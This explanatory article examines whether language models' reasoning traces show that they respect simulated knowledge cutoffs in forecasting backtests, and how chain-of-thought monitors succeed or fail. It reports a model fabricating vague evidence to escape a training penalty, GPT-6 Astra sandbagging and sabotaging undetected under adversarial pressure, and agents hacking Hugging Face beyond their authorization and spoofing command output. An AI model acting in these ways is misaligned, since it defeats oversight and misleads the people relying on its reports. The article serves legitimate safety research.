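When a question asks whether something had happened by a certain date, the model may recall the later event in order to follow the instruction, as in the trace about El Salvador and Bitcoin. Under Merchant and Levy's rule, this recall would count as hindsight. An auditor who only wants to know whether the answer fits the cutoff could reasonably accept it, but one who needs a forecast made without knowledge of the outcome should reject it.

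If developers also use the audit for training and penalize every mention, a model can avoid the penalty by writing less that an auditor can check. In an early version of *TEMPO*, the reward fell with each leaked claim but did not depend on whether the model cited its evidence. The model learned to make up vague evidence with safe dates. Within 50 training steps, the share of its evidence that it cited in its reasoning fell from 88% to 53%. Zhang and Stadie then changed the reward so that the model also had to cite its evidence and keep it varied.

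## When is reasoning text good evidence of what a model did?

Reasoning text is usually better evidence of what a model did than of what it didn't do. If a trace cites an election result from after the cutoff, an auditor can check the date and discard the forecast. A trace without such citations is good evidence that the model kept to the cutoff only if the model would usually have mentioned any later information it used.

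### Finding a violation and finding none

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that a model makes 1,000 forecasts and half of them leak. An audit flags 2% of the leaking traces and, by mistake, 0.2% of the innocent ones. These figures are invented, and they give the following counts:

| | Flagged | Clean |
|---|---|---|
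| Leaking forecasts | 10 | 490 |
| Innocent forecasts | 1 | 499 |

*P*(leak | flag) = (0.5 × 0.02) / (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.002) = 10/11 ≈ 91%

*P*(leak | clean) = (0.5 × 0.98) / (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.998) = 490/989 ≈ 49.5%

A flag raises the probability of leakage from 50% to 91%, but a clean trace lowers it only to 49.5%. If the researcher discarded the flagged forecasts, 490 of the remaining 989 would still be leaks, so her backtest would be about as contaminated as before. Ten clean traces for the same question would lower the probability only to 45.5%, assuming each trace had the same independent chance of a flag.

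Suppose a better audit flags 90% of the leaking traces and still only 0.2% of the others. It catches 450 leaks and misses 50. A flag then means leakage 99.8% of the time, and a clean trace lowers the probability of leakage to 50/549, or 9.1%. A clean trace deserves more trust here than in the previous example because this audit misses fewer leaks, but a reader can't see that difference in the traces, which could read exactly alike.

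The number of flags doesn't show it either. The first audit flags 11 forecasts in 1,000. The second would also flag about 11 if only 10 forecasts leaked, because it would catch 9 of them and wrongly flag about 2 others. A forecast with a clean trace would then have about a 0.1% chance of having leaked. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li and colleagues' audit flagged fewer than 2% of traces, which could mean either that the models rarely leaked or that they rarely mentioned their leaks. The forecast scores, rather than the flag rate, suggested the second explanation.

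A flag can be weak evidence of leakage when leakage is rare. If just 1% of forecasts leaked, only about 9% of the forecasts flagged by the first audit would have leaked. The auditor can rule out most false alarms by checking when the cited event happened, but a clean trace contains nothing she could check in the same way.

### Behaviour that has to pass through the text

An audit can catch most violations if the model can't commit them without writing about them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), bases much of its case for reading traces on this idea. It gives two reasons why a trace can expose misbehaviour. A model has to write out its reasoning to complete some tasks, and it tends to do so on others even when it doesn't have to.

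Language models sometimes have to write out their reasoning because of the design of the transformer, on which nearly all leading models are built. To produce a token, a transformer passes information up through a fixed stack of layers. A result from a late layer can't go back to an early one for further work unless the model writes it as a token and reads it in again. A long enough chain of steps, each of which depends on the one before, therefore has to pass through the text.

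A simplified calculation illustrates this. If a task takes *n* dependent steps, and the model can complete at most *k* of them before it has to write something down, the number of intermediate results it must write is at least

*n*/*k* − 1, with *n*/*k* rounded up

If a model can do at most 20 steps in a row without writing down a result, it has to write at least 9 intermediate results for a 200-step task and none for a one-step task.

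Traces have exposed misbehaviour. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" in their reasoning. They add that traces can reveal flaws in a test, including cases where a model has memorized the material. Researchers therefore have good reason to read the traces in a backtest, because if a model explicitly states one outcome from memory, it may have memorized others too.

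They don't claim that readable reasoning guarantees safety. A model could give words a private meaning, though they think current models mostly use words as people do, having learned from human text. A model could also do the incriminating part of its reasoning inside its layers and write out only harmless steps. They concede that when a task doesn't require written reasoning, monitoring "does not by itself produce strong evidence of safety".

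METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, took a related position in its 2025 post *CoT may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"*. Young summarizes the post as arguing that traces can be informative even when they are unfaithful. He considers his own results consistent with this, because the traces in his hint experiment often mentioned hints that the answers left out.

The necessity argument also limits what hint experiments can show. A commenter on the LessWrong page for *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* argued that a model can use an easy hint in a single pass through its layers, but still expected traces to expose plans that take many dependent steps, such as working out how to deceive the people training the model. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) supports this by citing earlier work that found written reasoning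 becomes a necessary part of the computation on sufficiently difficult tasks.

### Is this why cutoffs are a hard case?

Remembering who won an election takes almost no steps that build on earlier ones. If the necessity argument is right, a model should be able to leak the result without writing any reasoning, and the evidence suggests that models can. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, models that had to answer with only a number still did better on events they had seen in training, even when told to keep to the cutoff, although some may have reasoned privately. Boppana and colleagues found that models could usually give their eventual answer to recall questions before writing any reasoning.

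That can't be the whole explanation, because models don't need written steps to follow a planted hint either, yet some models acknowledged most of the hints that changed their answers. When a model can use information without writing it down, whether it mentions that information depends on what it tends to write. Cutoffs are probably a hard case because the instruction also discourages the model from writing about later events.

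A difficult forecast has the same problem. In the invented merger of Halden Foods, a model may need several paragraphs to weigh the precedents, and that reasoning may affect the forecast. But the model's memory that the merger went through can also change the final number without appearing in the text. The necessity argument applies to weighing the precedents, which takes many steps, but not to recalling the outcome, which can take too few to need writing down.

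If the argument is right, some leaks should be easier to find than others. For example, a model with a simulated cutoff of December 2022 might have to forecast the average of the twelve monthly inflation rates for 2023. If it has memorized only the monthly figures, it may have to write them down to average them, and an auditor would see them. If it has also memorized the published average, it can give that without writing down the monthly figures. Most backtest questions are about outcomes that the news reported directly, so the leaks that are harder to find are probably also more common. Researchers could test the argument by comparing how often an audit catches each kind of leak.

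### Detecting behaviour without a full explanation

Monitorability and faithfulness need separate measurements, because a trace can have one without the other. Young describes work by Meek and colleagues in which models seemed faithful but were hard to monitor because their traces left out key factors. Conversely, a model might write that it will cheat on a test but give a false reason for doing so. That trace is unfaithful, but a reader would still catch the cheating.

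To measure monitorability, researchers need more than the acknowledgement rate from a hint experiment. They also need to know how often the same signs appear when the behaviour didn't occur, just as the auditor in the first example needed both the 2% and the 0.2%. Suppose a model mentions a hint in 88% of the traces where it followed the hint, and also in 88% of those where it ignored it. The mentions then don't help a reader tell which answers the hint changed.

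Korbak and colleagues criticize faithfulness tests for using mostly simple questions and for not separating the reasoning a model has to write out from the reasoning it tends to write out. They recommend testing directly whether monitors catch misbehaving models and measuring how well models can reason without writing anything.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes a substitute that takes less work. It has a language model rate traces for legibility (roughly, how easily a reader can follow the text) and coverage (roughly, how much of the reasoning needed for the answer the text contains). Developers could use these ratings to notice a decline from one model to the next. The ratings wouldn't reveal the leak in the Halden Foods forecast, because an argument from real precedents can be clear and sufficient whether or not the model recalled the outcome.

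Many researchers nevertheless treat reasoning text as an explanation of the model. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) challenges this assumption and estimates how common it is. Of 1,000 papers from the previous year that used chain-of-thought reasoning in a model or dataset, 244 also presented it as a way to interpret models. The share was higher in medical AI (16 of 42 papers) and autonomous systems (17 of 27). These groups are small, but a wrong explanation in either field could do serious harm.

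### Monitorability in newer models

OpenAI researchers developed 13 tests of how well monitors can predict a model's behaviour from its reasoning. According to a summary by Winsome Marketing, a marketing firm, monitors did much better when they read the reasoning than when they saw only the model's actions, and longer reasoning generally helped. We would expect this from the necessity argument, although a longer trace also gives a monitor more text to work with.

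More recent results are less encouraging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, says this means that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI as calling the decrease "substantial" and reports that it appeared at most output lengths.

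OpenAI tested Astra both with and without incentives to evade its monitors. When OpenAI pushed it to evade them, Astra could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks that OpenAI's internal monitors missed. OpenAI stresses that its concern about evasion rests largely on these adversarial tests. A simulated cutoff falls between the two conditions, because the researcher doesn't ask the model to deceive anyone but does give it a reason to leave later events out of its text.

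OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning in ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. This inference follows the same logic as the necessity argument. It provides little reassurance about backtests, because a model needs very little reasoning to recall an outcome.

Astra can also control its reasoning text better than GPT-5.6 Sol when asked to. Forkast, a news site, reports controllability scores of 60.9% for Astra and 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's figure of 0.2% for GPT-5.5 covered only very long traces, so it may not be comparable. If a model can keep certain words out of its reasoning on request, it can presumably also leave out mentions of events after a cutoff, so a trace without them is weaker evidence that the model kept to the cutoff.

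Lower monitorability can also make good results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. OpenAI reports that Astra also did better on other alignment tests, so the improvement may well be real. But if the flags depended on the reasoning text, Astra could have misbehaved as often as Sol and received half as many flags because it mentioned the misbehaviour half as often.

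Changes in model design could weaken the necessity argument. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) covers reports that Astra uses looped transformers. A looped transformer passes information through some layers repeatedly before it writes a token, so it can complete more steps without writing. If the limit in the earlier calculation rose from 20 steps to 100, a task of 200 steps would require only one written intermediate result instead of nine. Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning.

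Training against a monitor can also make traces less informative, because a model may learn to write less revealing text while behaving as before.

### Reconstructing what agents were after

The reasoning of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by running commands) can be much more informative than the reasoning behind a single forecast. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) used agents' reasoning to study how, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

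The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, and they believed that an automatic scorer would check how they had solved their tasks. Their actions didn't make their aim clear. An agent that looked for private files might have wanted the answers, or it might have wanted to learn how the scorer worked. METR had a language model label the motives in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the hack during the same hour. An agent could have more than one motive:

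| Motive found in the reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 agents were labeled as mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30 as mainly looking for solutions or transcripts. METR didn't check these labels in detail and often found the two motives hard to separate, so the exact split is uncertain. Even so, the agents' reasoning helped METR conclude that they were mainly trying to understand the scorer rather than steal answers.

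The text was clearer on whether agents knew they had gone beyond their assignment. One agent wrote that the user had authorized only the target server, not Hugging Face's infrastructure. METR scanned 10 to 30 transcripts for this question and found no agent that had concluded the hack was an intended part of its task.

Command output is normally a more reliable record than reasoning text, but some agents had learned to falsify it, and their reasoning helped reveal this. METR found clear evidence of such falsification in at least 96 transcripts. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST", and the agent noted in its reasoning that the fake had worked. The agents showed little sign of disguising their reasoning. METR isn't sure why, but suggests that OpenAI's effort to avoid training on reasoning text may have contributed.

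METR also had other evidence to compare with the reasoning. It traced messages to the transcripts of the agents that sent them, so its account of who did what didn't depend only on the agents' reasoning. An auditor who suspects that a model remembered an election result has no such record to compare with the model's reasoning.

METR's investigation found only rare and weak reasoning about hiding from people, but METR warns that its scans could have missed clearer cases. Some agents gave malicious changes harmless-sounding descriptions, which is evidence of deception even without an explicit plan to deceive.

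The findings also depended on how METR read the text. By a narrow standard, at least 20% of agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates, which used looser criteria and included other kinds of tampering, were about 50%. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, to analyze them. Sol made errors that the investigators overlooked for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

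### What a trace can support

The ratings below assume the reader has the raw trace. A summary written by another model would be weaker evidence for all of these claims.

| Claim | Support from the trace | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model stated a fact from after the cutoff | Strong | The fact is in the text, and an auditor can check its date |
| An agent pursued a particular aim over many steps | Strong, if its actions fit | Long plans usually have to pass through the text |
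| An agent knew that an action was out of bounds | Strong, if it wrote this before acting | A reader can compare the statement with what the agent did next |
| A later fact changed the forecast | Weak | A model can mention a fact that makes no difference to its answer |
| One of several stated motives was the main one | Weak | The text may not show how much each motive mattered |
| The model had no long hidden plan | Weak | It would probably have to write intermediate results, but a reader might not recognize them |
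| The forecast used no knowledge from after the cutoff | None, from a clean trace alone | Recall needs no written steps, and the instruction discourages any mention of later events |
| The model wasn't trying to hide anything | None, from a clean trace alone | Successful concealment would also leave a clean trace |

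## How can adherence be tested without trusting the trace?

Researchers can use a model's answers alone to test whether it kept to a simulated cutoff, but they need something to compare those answers with. Ideally, they would use a copy of the same model that never learned the outcomes. Such a copy rarely exists, so they use substitutes, such as questions about later events, an older model, or events the model remembers poorly.

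### Comparing scores before and after the real cutoff

The simplest substitute for the trace is a set of questions about events after the model's real cutoff, as in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*. Comparing Brier scores on these questions with scores on questions about earlier events assumes that, without leakage, both sets would be equally difficult for the model.

The comparison also needs enough questions. If σ is the standard deviation of the scores and δ is the gap the researcher wants to detect, the number of questions on each side is

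*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ²

The value 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test would detect a real gap of this size four times out of five. For a gap of 0.07 and an assumed standard deviation of 0.25,

*n* = 2 × 2.8² × 0.25² / 0.07² = 200

Halving the gap to 0.035 raises the number to 800. The formula also treats the questions as independent, but scores on questions about the same election tend to rise and fall together. If the questions came in groups of five and the scores within a group had a correlation of 0.25, she would need twice as many.

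A long list of old questions can't make up for a short list of new ones. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira and colleagues criticize studies that report a large backtest and add a few later questions as a check. In that case, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the later questions. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* later questions right, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about

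√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With 60% accuracy on 50 later questions, the standard error is 6.9 percentage points. If leakage had added 10 points to the model's accuracy on the old questions, a one-sided test at the 5% level would miss it 58% of the time. Similar accuracy before and after the cutoff is therefore weak evidence that nothing leaked. Lopez-Lira and colleagues recommend using later questions for the main analysis if there are enough of them, and drawing no conclusions from the comparison if there aren't.

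### Using an older model to measure difficulty

If later questions are harder, an older model whose training data covers neither period should also do worse on them. In *FinCutBench*, Li and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B as this control. They asked four newer models for the quarterly earnings per share of 50 large US companies, giving only the company and the quarter. They counted an answer as correct if it was within 5 cents or 10% of the real figure, whichever was larger.

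In the table, "before" means the company published the results before the newer model's knowledge began to decline, and "after" means it published them once that knowledge had reached its low level.

| Model | Correct before | Correct after | Change in points | Change in the older model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.3% | 31.3% | −56.0 | −9.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51.7% | 25.3% | −26.3 | −10.0 |
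| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 40.3% | 29.7% | −10.7 | −10.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20.7% | 13.7% | −7.0 | −4.0 |

The older model's accuracy fell almost as much as Claude Haiku 5.5's, so the later figures were probably just harder to guess. Without this control, the drop for Claude Haiku 5.5 would look like evidence that it had memorized the earlier results.

The control mattered even more when the models had to forecast earnings from information published before the quarter began. Sol's average error rose from 0.14% to 0.30% of the share price, and the other models' errors also roughly doubled. The older model's error rose by a similar amount, and Li and colleagues found no significant difference between it and any of the newer models. Without the older model for comparison, the increases would have suggested heavy leakage. Sol could state most of the earlier results when asked, but its forecasts didn't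 clearly benefit from them.

Even with a control, a small sample can give misleading results. Li and colleagues also had the models rank 30 US assets by their returns each month. After their cutoffs, the four newer models' rank correlation fell by an average of 0.331 relative to the older model's, a significant drop. If leakage were the cause, we would expect the newer models to lead before the cutoff and roughly match the older model afterwards. Instead, they led by only 0.05 before and trailed by 0.28 after. Three of the four had only three months of data after the cutoff, so a few unusual months may explain much of the drop.

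### Finding the real cutoff

A before-and-after comparison also requires knowing when the model's knowledge ends. *FinCutBench* measures this cutoff, which Li and colleagues call a boundary, using 200 questions for each month, each asked three times without access to documents. Li and colleagues first test whether accuracy declines. If it does, they fit a curve that starts flat at a high level, falls in a straight line, and levels off at the boundary.

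Four older Qwen models answered the same questions to check that the newer questions weren't simply harder. Their accuracy stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing, while the accuracy of the five newer models in this check fell significantly more.

Treating a cutoff as a single date hides the gradual decline that the curve shows. Claude Haiku 5.5's stated and measured cutoffs are both June 2026, but its accuracy began to decline in October 2025. A researcher who split her questions at June would include months of weaker knowledge in the "before" group. Li and colleagues leave out the months of decline when they compare forecasts.

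The boundary also depends on the subject. For Claude Haiku 5.5, it was March 2026 for market-wide movements, June for industry news, and August for economics and policy. Some developers, including Qwen's, state no cutoff in the documentation that Li and colleagues used. Google gives a cutoff of March 2026 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but January 2025 for some domains.

GPT-6 Astra's stated cutoff is 30 April 2026. A model that knew everything up to that day and nothing later would first reach its low level in May, so Astra's measured boundary of June is only one month later than expected. A model may still know some facts from after its measured boundary, so a backtest is safer with a margin after that month.

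### Testing whether recall predicts accuracy

Researchers can compare events within the training period, so they don't have to match two periods. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, used the fact that a model remembers some outcomes better than others. If its forecasts are more accurate for the outcomes it remembers better, it may be using that memory.

They gave Llama-3.3-70B the name of a company and a date, and asked whether the share price had gone up or down that day. The permitted answers were "up", "down" and "unknown". They measured the probability that the model gave to each word and calculated what they call lookahead propensity:

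LAP = *P*(up) + *P*(down)

A LAP near 1 means the model gives a direction, and one near 0 means it answers "unknown". LAP measures how confidently the model claims to remember, not whether its answer is correct.

In July 2020, Kodak announced a government loan to produce ingredients for COVID-19 drugs. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, the current version of the study, includes the model's forecast based on a headline about the loan. The model called the news good for the share price and explained that the loan "boosts prospects". This explanation would pass an audit that looks for mentions of later events. But when Gao and colleagues gave the model only Kodak's name and the next day's date, it gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. The shares rose by as much as 318% that day.

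To test whether such memories affect forecasts, they fitted the regression

*Y* = β₁*F* + β₂LAP + β₃(*F* × LAP) + error

Here *Y* is the actual outcome and *F* is the model's forecast. The regression also includes terms that remove average differences between companies and between dates. If β₃ is positive, the forecasts predict outcomes better where the model's self-reported recall is higher.

The test tries to separate having a memory from using it. Gao and colleagues model a forecast as

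*F* = honest forecast + γ*L*ε

In this formula, *L* is the strength of the memory, ε is the part of the outcome that nobody could have predicted, and γ is how much the memory affects the forecast. If γ is 0, β₃ is also 0, however much the model remembers. A positive β₃ is evidence that γ is above 0, but it doesn't show how large γ is.

The model was tested on news headlines and on transcripts of earnings calls, in which companies discuss their results with investors. A *t*-value above about 2 is conventionally considered statistically significant.

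| | Headlines | Earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Share return the next day | Capital spending two quarters later |
| Data before the cutoff | 91,357 headlines, 2012–2023 | 106,994 company-quarters, 2006–2020 |
| Effect of the forecast when LAP is 0 | 0.141 | 0.534 |
| Additional effect when LAP is 1 (β₃) | 0.162 (*t* = 3.64) | 0.512 (*t* = 2.01) |
| Data after the cutoff | 7,568 headlines, 2024 | 6,744 company-quarters, calls from late 2023 to early 2024 |
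| *t*-value of β₃ after the cutoff | 1.06 | 1.35 |

For headlines, a forecast one step more positive was associated with a return 0.14 percentage points higher when the model reported no memory of the day, and 0.30 points higher when it reported remembering it with certainty. The result for earnings calls is weaker, as it is barely statistically significant and only 2.1% of the company-quarters had a LAP above 0.5.

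### How convincing is the recall test?

β₃ could be positive even if the model used no memory. Models remember dramatic, heavily reported days best, and news may also move prices more on those days, so a headline could predict returns better where LAP is high. The test's proof assumes that unpredictable price movements are equally large at every level of LAP, but Kodak's jump shows why that may not hold.

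Gao and colleagues take the lack of a significant β₃ after the cutoff as confirmation that memory caused the earlier result. But LAP was nearly zero for every headline in 2024, averaging about seven in a million, so it varied too little for the regression to have much chance of finding an effect. For capital spending, the recall answers also predicted outcomes after the cutoff (*t* = 2.98), which the model can't have remembered. Gao and colleagues don't discuss this result. Tiny differences in the probabilities may reflect a general impression of which companies invest heavily, so the recall question doesn't measure memory alone.

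Still, the recall test can reveal signs of leakage that a before-and-after comparison would miss. The headline forecasts predicted returns about twice as strongly in 2024 as in the training period, so that comparison would have shown no advantage on events seen in training.

The test also gives another reason to doubt stated cutoffs. Llama-3.3-70B has a stated cutoff of December 2023, but the slides by Gao and colleagues show that its average LAP for headlines fell from 0.88 in 2020 to 0.18 in 2022 and 0.016 in 2023. The model apparently remembered few daily price movements from the last year of its training data.

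Gao and colleagues didn't tell the model to ignore later knowledge when it made its forecasts. To test adherence, a researcher could run the forecasts with and without a cutoff instruction and estimate β₃ for each. If the instruction worked and β₃ measured leakage, β₃ should fall to about zero with the instruction. The researcher would need access to the probabilities of the answer words and would have to adapt the test for models that always reason before they answer.

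### When a model fails to recall an outcome

A model that answers "unknown" may still have memorized the outcome. Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that a memory test can only give a lower bound on what a model has memorized, because another prompt might elicit more. If memorized information that the recall test missed improved forecasts on low-LAP days, the test would underestimate leakage.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model. When they asked for Apple's share price at the end of a month, the model's average error was 36%. When they included the prices from the previous two months, the error fell to 6%. They see this as a sign that the first question missed some of what the model knew. But much of the improvement needn't involve memory, since last month's price is a good guess for this month's. The extra prices also reduced the error for months after the model's real cutoff,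 from 15% to 4%.

Even if this example is weak, a correct and very precise answer can show that a model memorized a figure, but a model that fails to answer may still have memorized it.

### Hiding names and dates

Researchers can also try to stop the model from recognizing the case by masking the text, which means replacing names, places, dates and numbers with placeholders, before asking for a forecast. Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested masking by asking GPT-4o to name the company in masked earnings calls. It was correct for every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, 66% of calls by large companies, and 31% of calls by small ones.

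The model rarely identified the exact quarter, except for Apple, where it succeeded 93% of the time. Identifying the company without the quarter is less useful for recalling a particular result, but the model could still draw on what it learned about the company's performance over the years.

Masking worked better on single headlines. For the largest companies, GPT-4o named the right one 7.5% of the time, hardly more than the 7.0% it would have scored by always naming the company with the most headlines. But masking may also leave little to base a forecast on, because, as Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out, the details useful for forecasting are often the ones that identify the company.

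### Can anyone show that a prompt worked?

Lopez-Lira and colleagues also argue that no prompt can solve the problem. A researcher wants the answer the model would have given if its training had stopped at the simulated cutoff. A prompt doesn't change the weights, so she sees only how the fully trained model answers under an instruction. A correct forecast could come from skill or memory, and a wrong one could be a real forecasting error or the result of the model using its knowledge of the period to imitate a forecaster who got it wrong.

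A proof shows that any answer from the prompted model is compatible with every possible answer from the model a researcher wants but doesn't have. The proof assumes only that some set of weights could produce each answer. Without a further assumption about how the two models are related, one model's answer gives no information about the other's.

A prompt may work, but the proof by Lopez-Lira and colleagues shows that a researcher can't confirm this from answers alone without adding an assumption, such as equal difficulty before and after the cutoff. They make such an assumption themselves when they treat implausibly high accuracy as a sign that an instruction failed. Their proof also covers training a model to forget, because a researcher can't tell from the model's answers whether it has forgotten information or is hiding it. The same doubt therefore applies to the models that Ding and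 colleagues trained to respect a cutoff.

Their results with simulated cutoffs are more mixed than their abstract suggests. They told GPT-4o to use nothing from after 2010 and asked whether US economic growth was above 2.5% in later quarters. When the instruction appeared only in the system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions, the model was right 98% of the time. When it also appeared in the user's message, the model refused to answer for 38 of 51 quarters and was right on 69% of the rest. They compare the 98% with 40% accuracy for quarters after the model's real cutoff, but the 40% is based on at most six quarters.

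In another test, they asked GPT-4o for the closing value of the S&P 500 share index and told it to use nothing from after the previous day. Its average error was 0.81%, compared with 0.61% without the instruction, and they conclude that the instruction had little effect. However, GPT-4o could have come about as close by remembering only the previous day's value, which it was allowed to use. When they gave it the two previous values for days after its actual knowledge cutoff, the error was 0.64%. How often it correctly predicted whether the index would rise or fall is better evidence of leakage. It was right 70% of the time under the instruction, but only 54% of the time on the days after its cutoff.

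To obey a cutoff, a model must also know which events came before it. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman, in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, had GPT-4.1 put US presidents in chronological order. It sorted 96% of lists of two names correctly, 36% of lists of ten and none of the lists of thirty. GPT-5 sorted every list correctly at medium or high reasoning effort. Failing such a test is a reason to doubt that a model can follow a cutoff instruction, but passing doesn't show that the model will follow one.

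### Removing the knowledge

The most reliable way to keep an outcome out of a forecast is to ask for the forecast before the event happens, which is called live forecasting. Unlike a test on events after a model's stated cutoff, this doesn't depend on the stated date being right. The researcher still has to check that the outcome isn't already known, since a question can stay listed after its outcome has been reported.

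Live forecasting measures how well a model forecasts, not whether it obeys a simulated cutoff, because the outcomes have not happened yet and the model cannot use them. Once enough questions have resolved, the live scores can serve as the "after" group in a comparison with backtest scores.

Another option is to train a model only on text written before a given date, as with DatedGPT. ChronoGPT belongs to a family of chronologically consistent models, whose developers train successive versions on text in date order. A version trained up to 2015 can then forecast 2016 without having read about it, provided the documents are dated correctly.

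These models are much less capable than the ones most people use. Gao and colleagues list 1.3 billion parameters for DatedGPT, 1.5 billion for ChronoGPT and 4 billion for the similar Point-in-Time LM, and consider all three limited compared with frontier models. Llama-3.3-70B is more than 17 times the size of Point-in-Time LM. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman add that training models like these three takes a lot of computing power and can use only documents with known dates.

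A weak forecaster could still be useful for testing adherence. Suppose a researcher has two versions of a small model, one trained up to 2015 and the other up to 2020. She asks both about 2016 and tells the newer version to use nothing from after 2015. If the newer version does much better, the instruction probably failed. This comes close to the ideal comparison, since both versions have the same design and answer the same questions. The newer version may also be a better forecaster in general, which she could check by asking both about events after 2020. Small models may memorize less, though, so the result might not hold for larger ones.

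### Testing other information constraints

The ideal comparison is easy to make when the forbidden information is in the prompt. To test whether a model ignores a hint, a researcher can add a third run to the usual hint experiment, with both the hint and an instruction to ignore it. If *p* is the share of answers that match the hint in each case, the part of the hint's effect that remains despite the instruction is

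(*p*ᵢ − *p*₀) / (*p*ₕ − *p*₀)

where *p*₀ is the share without the hint, *p*ₕ the share with it, and *p*ᵢ the share with both the hint and the instruction. If the shares are 10%, 60% and 25%, the remaining effect is 15/50, or 30%. She doesn't have to assume that two sets of questions are equally hard, because the questions are the same each time.

| Constraint | Can the researcher remove the information? | Comparison |
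|---|---|---|
| Ignore a hint | Yes | The same question without the hint |
| Don't use a private record | Yes | The same task with the record deleted or changed |
| Use only documents from before a date | Yes | The same question without the later documents |
| Keep to a simulated cutoff | Usually not | Later events, an older model or weakly remembered events |
| Ignore what you know about a product | Usually not | An invented product with a similar name |

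The recall test could also work for remembered facts other than dates. For example, a researcher could ask a model what it knows about each of many products, then check whether its supposedly uninformed ratings match the facts more closely for the products it knows best.

Deleting information from the prompt is a reliable test only if the model hasn't also learned it in training. If a researcher removes a news article and the forecast stays the same, the model may have ignored the article, or it may have learned the same news in training. Invented records avoid this problem because the model can't have learned them before the test.
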